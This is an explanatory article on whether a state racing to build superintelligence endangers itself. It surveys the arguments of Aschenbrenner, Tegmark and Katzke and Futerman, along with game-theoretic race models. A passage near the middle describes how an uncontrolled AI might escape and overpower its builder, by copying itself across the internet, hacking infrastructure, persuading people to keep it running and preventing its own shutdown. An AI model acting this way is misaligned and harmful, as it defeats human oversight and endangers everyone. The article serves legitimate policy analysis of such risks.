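# Uncontrolled superintelligence as a threat to the state that builds it

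## What does it mean to call superintelligence a threat to its builder?

Superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet. In 2024 several prominent figures in the American technology industry, and then a congressional commission, urged the United States to build it before China, citing national security. Some people who brief governments also start from national security but conclude that a state racing to superintelligence endangers itself, because it may lose control of what it builds. This is the own-security argument. Its proponents appeal to the nation's own survival, which defence ministries exist to protect, rather than asking a government to put humanity before the nation.

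### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI roughly as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, and superintelligence means AI more capable than that, but writers do not always distinguish the two. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, concedes that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control it.

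The builder state is the state on whose territory or under whose authority someone develops a superintelligence. If a private company in California built one, the United States would be the builder state, even if the government had not requested the system.

Racing means developing AI faster than is safe for fear that a rival will otherwise get ahead. A government that funds chips, power stations and research to grow its economy is not racing in this sense. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the strategy of a superintelligence race, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged that the US government's dominant aim was still a general technological lead over China. They considered a race to superintelligence a separate policy that had so far had little influence on military or industrial plans.

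Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' will and they cannot correct or stop it. Both conditions must hold, so engineers who shut down a system that is deleting files it should keep have had an accident but have not lost control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) instead treats loss of control as a matter of degree. The phrase already appears in legislation, including California's Senate Bill 53 and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, but Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published the playbook, complains that policymakers have no shared understanding of what it means in concrete terms. Two officials who say they worry about loss of control may therefore have quite different events in mind.

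A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough to overcome any rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman name two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to provide one. The jump in military capability must come too fast for other states to match it or interfere, and it must leave nuclear powers unable to credibly threaten retaliation. If deterrence held, the state with the best AI would still face an enemy that could destroy its cities.

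The last term, securitization, comes from the study of international relations. It means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, which moves it out of ordinary politics and into security policy, where budgets are larger, secrecy is normal and governments will consider measures they would otherwise refuse. Advocates of racing securitize the rival's AI, while advocates of restraint try to securitize the state's own. Critics distrust securitization itself. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security (2025)* accuses AI technologists of using the pretence of an arms race and speculative talk of existential risk to throw out existing safety thresholds. If that is right, security language can justify speed at least as easily as caution.

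### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest statement of the case in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a state with superintelligence would in effect employ billions of automated scientists and engineers, working day and night, and might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition had weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead and defeated that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

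Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so the comparison does not show that a nuclear power could be disarmed. The rest of Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly conjecture. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage launchers behind enemy lines, and robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. His closest thing to evidence is that Israel, with allied help, stopped almost all of some 300 missiles that Iran had fired at it. Stopping them falls far short of disarming a nuclear power, and he admits that nobody knows what frictions would slow the science.

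In Aschenbrenner's account, the rival is China. He argued that its 7-nanometre chips were good enough for the purpose, that in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and that its spies could take the key algorithms, or a finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories. A dictator who built superintelligence first could replace soldiers and police with machines that never disobey, so he would no longer need to fear a coup or an uprising, and defeat would be permanent. Aschenbrenner was predicting a Chinese effort that would begin "if and when" the Communist Party recognised the importance of AGI, and he could not point to an existing one.

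Aschenbrenner also addresses the problem of control. He expects "extreme safety risks" during the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. He says the United States may have to stop for six months in the middle of it, or turn much of its computing power over to safety work, and he argues that only a country well ahead could do so. A country with a two-year lead could use some of that time for safety, but one with a two-month lead would have no margin. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a country that cheated would benefit from a few months' head start. He suggests instead that once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits. Aschenbrenner and the advocates of restraint thus mostly agree that a builder might lose control,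 but disagree about whether being ahead makes that less likely. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essay's forecasts, Dubach observes that the essay's plan for the government to take over the leading laboratories depends on AI staying controllable.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related strategy in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mainly about the good that AI might do. In his version, a coalition of democracies takes the lead. As Daily Maverick (2024) summarised it, AI's promises will come to nothing unless constitutional democracies prevail, and Western military power is crucial to that. Katzke and Futerman quote his call for "robust military superiority" and his hope that it might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without an equal. Tegmark,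 in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the Pentagon, call the strategy "entente", while others privately prefer "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark thinks the strategy runs against American national security.

Amodei has never been complacent about AI. In January 2026, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a sequel about the dangers (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In it, he doubts whether human institutions are mature enough to wield the power that AI is about to give them.

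The idea reached an official body in November 2024. Congress had created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report each year on how the economic relationship with China affects national security. The Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) first recommends that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part of that definition describes superintelligence, so the Commission was asking for a race to build it. It recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, and matching funding, for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the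 secretary of defense give items the project needed a "DX Rating", which gives a defence programme's orders priority over a supplier's other orders.

The AGI recommendation contains no condition about safety or control. The brevity of such lists does not explain the omission, because further down the same list the Commission asks for innovation in the commercial space industry "as quickly as possible while maintaining safety as a top priority".

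Reactions to the Commission's recommendation were mixed. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, described the Commission as well respected in Washington and said every AI policy researcher's phone lit up over the recommendation. The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist, called the evidence behind it "threadbare". A year later, in November 2025, the Commission's top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. But the Commission's paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) still describes a struggle over AI that will shape the global balance of power for decades.

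### Three dangers under one name

Someone who tells a minister that superintelligence threatens the country may mean that a rival state might control one and use it to coerce or conquer the country, that a small group at home might control one and use it against fellow citizens, or that it might be under no one's control.

Aschenbrenner's chapter contains all of these threats. Most of it is about the foreign dictator, but he also writes of superintelligence "going awry", and he concedes that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. A reader can finish the chapter convinced that superintelligence is a matter of national security without noticing which threat that belief is based on.

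The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Building superintelligence first is at least an intelligible response to a rival who might build it, but it doesn't protect against a danger at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that an advantage decisive against foreign armies would also be decisive against the rest of the country. Whoever ran the system, whether a company, a project leader or a part of the security establishment, would be far better placed to carry out a coup. Law, oversight and the division of powers protect against that, and they would be needed even if the system obeyed every instruction perfectly, because its obedience is what would make the coup possible.

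The own-security argument concerns a superintelligence that nobody controls. The state that built it has won the AGI race, or is about to, but the system does not follow instructions. The state has no foreign enemy to deter or domestic conspirator to arrest. Military writers have noticed that winning the race does not remove this danger. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win and in the same sentence refers to existential risks that "remain for any winner".

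Calling uncontrolled superintelligence a threat to its builder means that the builder would be among those harmed, who in the worst case would include everyone. The political scientist Nathan Sears, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, reasoned that there can be no states without people, so a threat to the existence of humankind is also a threat to the survival of every nation. Even a government that cares only about its own country therefore has a reason to care. In this own-security argument, the harm comes from the builder's own machine, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) it comes from other states. MAIM is a proposal under which states would hold back from superintelligence because rivals would sabotage the attempt.

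### An older worry: Danzig's "Technology Roulette"

The idea that a state might lose control of its own technology reached the American security establishment before the present debate on superintelligence. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy under President Clinton, raised it in *Technology Roulette*, a report CNAS published in May 2018. The panel at its launch the following week included a retired general who had been vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as well as officials from the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

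Danzig accepted that the American military had strong reasons to seek technological superiority, but he denied that superiority is the same as security. New technologies such as AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems are complex and opaque, and they interact with one another in ways their designers do not foresee. He concluded from the record of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks that these new technologies would produce accidents, unplanned effects and openings for sabotage, and that the American national security establishment would on various occasions "lose control of what it creates".

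Danzig argued that superiority does not prevent accidents, even if it deters deliberate attacks, as its defenders usually say. Innovation tends to make accidents more likely, because other countries soon copy it and some of them will take less care. He took little comfort in keeping "humans in the loop", which means requiring a person to approve what a machine does, and thought its value was declining. He also said that nobody could reliably estimate the risk. His remedies were modest compared with his diagnosis. He recommended planning for failures, designing systems that can recover from them, and working with adversaries on reporting systems, shared controls, norms and treaties.

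The own-security argument developed from Danzig's, but the two differ. Danzig describes many losses of control, most of them partial, that a country can survive and should prepare for. He was not writing about a single system more capable than the armed forces of the state that built it, and he did not propose that the United States stop building. Later writers considered a greater danger. Katzke and Futerman borrow his title when they call superintelligence an extreme case of "technology roulette".

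### How far an official accepts the danger

Danzig also shows that people can take loss of control seriously to very different extents, so it is not enough to ask whether an official does. Three degrees of acceptance are worth distinguishing.

The weakest way to call superintelligence a threat is simply to mention it, as when a minister lists loss of control alongside deepfakes and unemployment in a conference speech. This is evidence that the minister's speechwriters have come across the phrase, but perhaps not of much else.

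Officials go further when they treat loss of control as a danger to their own country. For example, an intelligence chief could tell a parliamentary committee that the country's own laboratories might produce a system that nobody there could stop. Warning that foreign laboratories are reckless does not count, because an official could do so while having complete confidence in the laboratories at home.

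The strongest degree is restraint, where the official limits the country's own development because of the danger. Export controls on chips are not evidence of restraint at home, because they slow a rival. A company that halts its own training run does not show that its government accepts the danger. A government that slows its developers to protect jobs or police speech may end up with less dangerous AI, but it has not acted on a fear of losing control.

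By this measure, Danzig, who had left office by 2018, treated loss of control as a danger to the United States but went no further. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call about AI but needed to "get out of bed". The Commission's 2024 call for an AGI programme does not mention loss of control.

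## How does the argument turn the case for racing against itself?

Danzig expected the American military to lose control of some of what it created, but he did not ask it to stop building. Max Tegmark did, at least for AGI. Tegmark runs a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. He made his case in October 2024 in *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion*, his essay against the entente strategy, and again in November, after the Commission recommended its AGI programme.

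### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark calls the race to build AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one succeeds. A government therefore gains nothing by being first, unlike in an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. He expects superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because a machine better than people at AI research could improve and copy itself.

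Tegmark's argument depends on a forecast that companies will probably build AGI before anyone works out how to control it, and that the uncontrolled system would then be likely to overthrow the US government and every other human centre of power. He argues that racing brings this closer because a Western race all but guarantees a Chinese one, and both sides will then cut corners on safety. To support the forecast, he points out that most safety training teaches a language model not to say harmful things, which may leave harmful aims in place, and that the leading companies spend much less on control than on capability. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling an AGI.

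Tegmark (2024) was blunter in his November statement, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calling the Commission's proposal an "insidious growing threat to US national security". He argued that the country's critical infrastructure, including its nuclear and financial systems, would have little protection against a far greater intelligence. He accused the Commission's report of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable.

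Tegmark overstates how far experts agree. He wrote that the pre-eminent experts agree that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that a race would almost inevitably produce an uncontrollable one. A month later, Katzke and Futerman described experts as divided on how hard control would be. Tegmark also cites a 2023 warning signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By his own account, it said that AGI could cause human extinction, which someone can sign while thinking it probably won't. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) defends the more cautious claim that going fast is not clearly good even for someone purely selfish.

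Tegmark proposes "tool AI" as an alternative to the race, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Each country would allow any tool that met its national safety standards and would forbid AGI until someone showed how to control it, much as regulators keep a drug off the market until its maker has tested it. He expects the United States and China to do this separately, out of self-interest, and to cooperate afterwards. He told the Web Summit technology conference in 2024 that he believed both countries would ensure safety standards, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. But because tool AI must be controllable by definition, a regulator would still have to judge which systems qualify, and a company confident in its safety work would say that its own did. Tegmark's argument gives such a company, or an official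 who believes the company, little reason to stop.

### Granting the racers' assumptions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman make an internal critique of the case for racing. They adopt two of its assumptions, without arguing for them, and show where they lead. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to develop it. The second is that states know this and act rationally to survive. Without that knowledge, a government would have no motive to race.

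Their argument about control then runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence could overcome the forces of a superpower, as advocates of racing believe.
2. If the builder state lost control of the system, it could overcome the builder's forces too.
3. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's capabilities grew very fast, and control is hardest when they do.
4. A race leaves less time and money for work on control.

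A state that races because it believes the first of these statements therefore has a reason to fear its own project.

The argument depends mainly on the link between speed and danger. To be decisive, a state's advantage would have to hold against every plausible coalition of armies and other advanced AI systems at the time. The leader is most likely to get that far ahead through a sudden jump in AI capability, perhaps because AI systems have taken over AI research and each generation speeds up the development of the next. A control method that works on today's system may fail on one many times more capable, and a sudden jump would leave engineers very little time to invent another.

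Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they end their discussion of it by saying that the racers' assumption implies a "high" probability. Their reasoning shows only that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence arrives in a sudden jump than if it arrives slowly. The probability could be much higher with a sudden jump and still be small.

Advocates of racing also reply that safety research may depend on having advanced systems, both to study and to do some of the research. If so, slowing AI would slow safety work as well, and the extra years would achieve little. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this reply before arguing against racing. The reply is a fair point against a simple delay, but it does not help a state that moves researchers from control to capability in order to keep up, which is what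 Katzke and Futerman expect of a race. Their shorter version for policy readers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), adds that a military programme would need secrecy, which would rule out the open collaboration that hard technical problems require.

### Three barriers for the winner

Katzke and Futerman think a state must pass three barriers to win, of which the first is war and the second is loss of control. If China believed that an American superintelligence would cancel out its nuclear deterrent, it might attack the project while it still could, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

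They see three ways for the United States to escape this danger, none of them attractive:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide the project, but it would have to conceal power use, supply chains and the movements of well-known researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
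- China might hold back because it thought it could win. In that case the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on safety.

An attack is far from certain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also worry about war but doubt that either power would attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, especially while policymakers see superintelligence as science fiction. They think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

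The last barrier is the danger of a coup at home by whoever controls the system. A race increases this danger because the project would have to be quick and secret, and the public might learn of it only after the new balance of power was in place. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. That makes the control problem harder, because the builder would need a system that disobeys only in the right cases.

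A state could be fairly confident of passing each barrier and still be unlikely to pass them all. Katzke and Futerman give no figures, but if a state had an 80 per cent chance at each barrier it reached, it would pass all three only about half the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list more ways to fail, including an accumulation of disruptions that society cannot absorb and a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems that each follow instructions. Because these dangers rest on different assumptions, dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the others.

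### Could it defeat its builder, and would it?

A superintelligence that could help a state defeat its rivals might not be able to defeat the state itself. In Aschenbrenner's account, the state builds weapons with the system's help, and without them the system would have only designs. Katzke and Futerman, however, give a reason to think it would have weapons. Nuclear arms need human operators, whereas much of a superintelligence's military value would lie in its acting on its own. A state that wanted the full advantage would therefore have to put its forces under the system's command, which would make the state more vulnerable to it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that even a system without an army might spread copies of itself over the internet, break into critical infrastructure, persuade people to keep it running, or offer its source code to foreign governments. These are conjectures,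 but the builder's nuclear deterrent would be of little use against any of these actions, because the system might be running in the builder's own data centres.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat an army might try to, because engineers may give it the wrong goals or it may form a mistaken version of the right ones, and power is useful for almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues stress that the system need not be hostile to harm people. It might do so as a side effect, for instance by using up resources they need, and it would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could achieve almost none of its aims once off. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam, without any malice toward the ants.

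Neither paper claims to have proved that a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours. Rendall and colleagues call this uncertain. They mention the suggestion that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. They reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligence leads to moral insight, and that a machine with that insight might not act on it.

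A defence official may not need the matter settled, because military planners usually prepare for what an adversary could do rather than what it says it intends. But the United States does not plan for a British nuclear attack, because it has long experience of British intentions. It would have no such experience with a new superintelligence, so the official would have to rely on evidence from weaker systems.

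### If the advantage is only gradual

Many officials do not expect AI to provide a decisive advantage. They think of it as something like electricity, which makes a country richer and its armed forces better as it spreads through the economy. The argument takes the assumption of a decisive advantage from the case for racing, so it cannot persuade people who reject that assumption. Katzke and Futerman accept this because they argue only against a race to superintelligence.

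They also argue that a slow lead would rarely become decisive. Rivals would see it coming and could steal the technology or attack the project. The benefits would also spread across borders, so a country could stay competitive without being at the frontier. Gwern Branwen makes a similar point in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on his website, asking what good it does to reach AGI a year or two before China and then stand by while China catches up.

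Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and do not call this sort of competition a race. They say that a race needs a finish line, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Losing would also be much less frightening, because the losers could catch up. Advocates of racing therefore face a dilemma. If superintelligence would be decisive, losing control of it could be fatal to the state that builds it, but if it would not be decisive, a state could bear coming second and would have less reason to take risks with safety.

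The dilemma is a stronger argument against those who say the country must win at any cost than against an official who wants faster growth and better weapons than China has. Such an official could approve each improvement on its merits, and the country could reach superintelligence without anyone having decided to race for it. *The Manhattan Trap* offers no objection to these individual improvements. Danzig's argument about accidents is a better reply to this official, since it applies even to technologies far too weak to defeat a superpower.

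Rendall and colleagues report a different doubt from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. If he is right, superintelligence would not give its builder the decisive military advantage that both the case for racing and Katzke and Futerman's critique assume. The builder might still be in danger, because a system could do great damage at home even if it couldn't find foreign nuclear-armed submarines.

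### How probable must loss of control be?

In the AI Frontiers version, Katzke and Futerman write that people can see why racing is dangerous without being certain that control would be difficult. In the longer paper, they say that a "non-negligible probability" of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough for both countries to prefer that neither builds superintelligence. Tegmark would tolerate even less risk. He wants AGI to meet numerical limits like those for other dangerous technology, such as nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001 per cent a year.

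But an official also has to consider what happens if the country holds back, as Katzke and Futerman's own example shows. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and puts the chance of a fatal loss of control at 10 per cent. If it abstains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. If the United States cares only about its own survival and regards those outcomes as equally bad, it will build despite the substantial risk, because 10 per cent is less than 20.

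Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar comparison about military AI in general when he said, as quoted by Lawfare, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He already accepts that imperfect alignment is risky, so telling him that the risk is real would not answer his argument.

The result of the example depends partly on treating subjugation and extinction as equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton thought extinction was worse. When discussing whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. If the whole 20 per cent stood for Chinese dominance, an official who thought extinction more than twice as bad as subjugation would hold back at the same odds.

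Katzke and Futerman do not rely on Compton's view. They think that China, too, would rather abstain if it could trust the United States to do the same, so American restraint could lower the 20 per cent. If the figure fell below 10 per cent, the official in the example would do better not to build, even if no more worried about control than before.

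## When is restraint in a state's own interest?

China's 20 per cent in that example depends partly on what the United States does. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on one another in this way. Each player picks a strategy, and each combination of strategies gives every player a payoff, a number for how much that player values the result. A combination is stable, and is called a Nash equilibrium, if no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. A Nash equilibrium can still be bad for every player.

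*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work on AI races builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. Disaster becomes more likely with more teams and more enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also becomes more likely when the teams know more about one another.

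### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Promises to hold back are unreliable because each side would gain by breaking them.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is dangerous enough to create a trust dilemma instead. In a trust dilemma, a state prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and it races only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

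| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 each | State 0, rival 2 |
| **State races** | State 2, rival 0 | 1 each |

(The printed table shows a dilemma only if the reader takes the column player's payoff first. In the usual order, holding back would always be best.) The numbers are illustrative and do not follow from the earlier example with its 10 per cent risk.

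This game has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both sides out of a race. But that conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 2.5, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but a state would need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back.

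Katzke and Futerman do not expect promises to provide this confidence, because no realistic penalty for breaking one would deter a state that thought its survival was at stake. They rely instead on verification, which does not change the payoffs but lets each side see what the other is doing. They cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a favourable case for verification, since a project would need huge data centres that look different from ordinary commercial ones, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. They admit that control would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

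*Racing to the Precipice* finds that knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous, which also complicates inspections. If this is right, inspectors should ideally report whether a state is building a superintelligence without revealing how close it could get.

### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

The following simple example, which uses invented figures, shows what determines which game two states are in.

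Two equally capable states can each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing safely to its rival is worth 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5. If a superintelligence escapes control, both get −C, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing to the rival. A state that races alone is sure to get there first, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both race, they cut more corners, so the risk is 25 per cent, and each has an even chance of winning. A state can then expect these payoffs:

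| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **State races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.375 − 0.25C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better once C exceeds about 2.33. If the rival races, a state that pauses gives up its chance of winning but removes ten percentage points of risk, which is worth doing once C exceeds 3.75. There are therefore three ranges:

- If C is below about 2.33, each state races whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma.
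- If C is between 2.33 and 3.75, each state does what it expects the other to do, and they are in a trust dilemma.
- If C is above 3.75, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Now suppose that the risk is 15 per cent whether one state races or both do. A state facing a racing rival gets −0.15C if it pauses and 0.425 − 0.15C if it races. Racing is better by 0.425 however large C is, because the risk is the same either way and racing gives the state a chance of winning. Both states would still rather pause together once C exceeds 2.33, but neither would pause if it expected the other to race.

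An official can therefore believe that superintelligence might destroy the country and still have a self-interested reason to race. Anyone arguing that a state should pause alone must show both that the danger is great and that a second racer adds to it, for instance by forcing the first to hurry.

The result also depends on how much a state values a world in which both states pause. The 0.5 assumed here is halfway between the values of dominating the rival and being at its mercy. A state that mainly wants to be left alone might value mutual restraint at 0.9. It would never race against a pausing rival, even if it thought a catastrophe no worse than defeat, because racing would be worth at most 0.85 to it. This helps explain how Katzke and Futerman can treat subjugation and extinction as equally bad and still arrive at a trust dilemma, since they assume that states want security rather than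 dominance. A state that wanted dominance and valued mutual restraint at only 0.2 would race against a pausing rival unless C exceeded 4.33.

### A model with a leader and a laggard

The two states in this example are equally capable, which the United States and China may not be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, allows one state to be ahead and argues that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. Anyone can check the algebra, so the affiliation matters mainly because it may have influenced the choice of assumptions.

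The model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. It is 0 if they are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so if W is 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, has the same meaning as in the example when W is 1. Both states get −C if the winner loses control.
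- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead counts. The larger it is, the closer the contest comes to a coin toss.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses has the same effect on a state's chance of winning as 0.15 more capability. If the two are level and σ is 0.1, it raises that chance from 50 to about 82 per cent. However, a state that races and wins faces a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins faces none.

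Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one dataset of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. These figures describe the total danger, but the model should include only the part that pausing would remove. Assuming that pausing removes all of it biases the result towards restraint.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it eventually, even if both pause. Their moratorium is thus closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to a permanent ban.

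The appendix gives the value of C at which each state should switch from racing to pausing. Let r be the 15 per cent risk, and let q be the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. The state should pause in these cases:

- If the rival pauses: C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1
- If the rival races: C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Both thresholds rise with W and q. A catastrophe must be worse to deter a state that has more to lose by coming second or is more likely to come second. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with σ at 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. The second is so high because the rival will probably win even if one state pauses alone, so pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent.

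Roussel and colleagues describe four possible situations, which they call worlds:

- In *Preemption*, both states race. For the two level states above, this happens if C is below 1.59.
- In *Trust*, both pause or both race, depending on what each expects. This happens if C is between 1.59 and 8.86.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. This happens if C is above 8.86.
- In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This cannot happen between equals.

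For an example of Subversion, suppose the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2 and everything else stays the same. It has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice, so it would gain little by racing. The laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing alone. If C is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard does not, and if C is above 3.56, both pause.

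This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a country well ahead has time to work on safety. But the lead doesn't make the laggard more cautious. If the leader pauses, the laggard's threshold is 3.56, more than twice what it would be if the two were level. A leader that pauses may therefore have to persuade the laggard that a catastrophe would be terrible for both of them.

The thresholds also depend on the other variables. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for level states fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 0.76 and 2.16, because racing improves a state's chances by less. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, they fall to about 0.81 and 5.91. A government could therefore move from one situation to another without changing its view of the danger, because it came to think the prize was smaller or the contest harder to predict.

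Nobody knows what value of C a government would choose. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the first AI safety summits and the founding of government safety institutes. This evidence is weak, because an official can sign a declaration or open an institute without giving up anything in the race. They also acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

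### How large is the prize?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma in steps, starting from the racers' own view of the game. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0. That is a prisoner's dilemma. They then make three changes:

1. They lower a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does.
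2. They lower racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may gain less than it hopes. A state now does equally well either way if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races.
3. They raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. Only now is it a trust dilemma.

The numbers are meant to be read for their order rather than their size. The danger of a race does not change the game by itself, partly because the game includes that danger only when both states race, although a state racing alone could also lose control. In the example with C, the lone racer's risk makes pausing attractive.

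Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about what the winner would gain are therefore important. They think a state might need a far wider lead to defeat its rivals than advocates of racing tend to imagine, perhaps level 30 against level 15 rather than a lead of one level. They also cite the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which a state cannot build quickly while robotics improves slowly.

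A wide lead may be hard to get and to keep. If each further advance takes more computing power and data, catching up is easier than staying in front. Followers can also train their systems on answers from the leader's, or catch up through theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would stop the most determined and best-resourced states.

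An intelligence explosion could still produce a wide lead, but if the builder lost control, no state would have the advantage. In the other model, these are reasons to think W is below 1, which lowers the value of C at which a state should pause.

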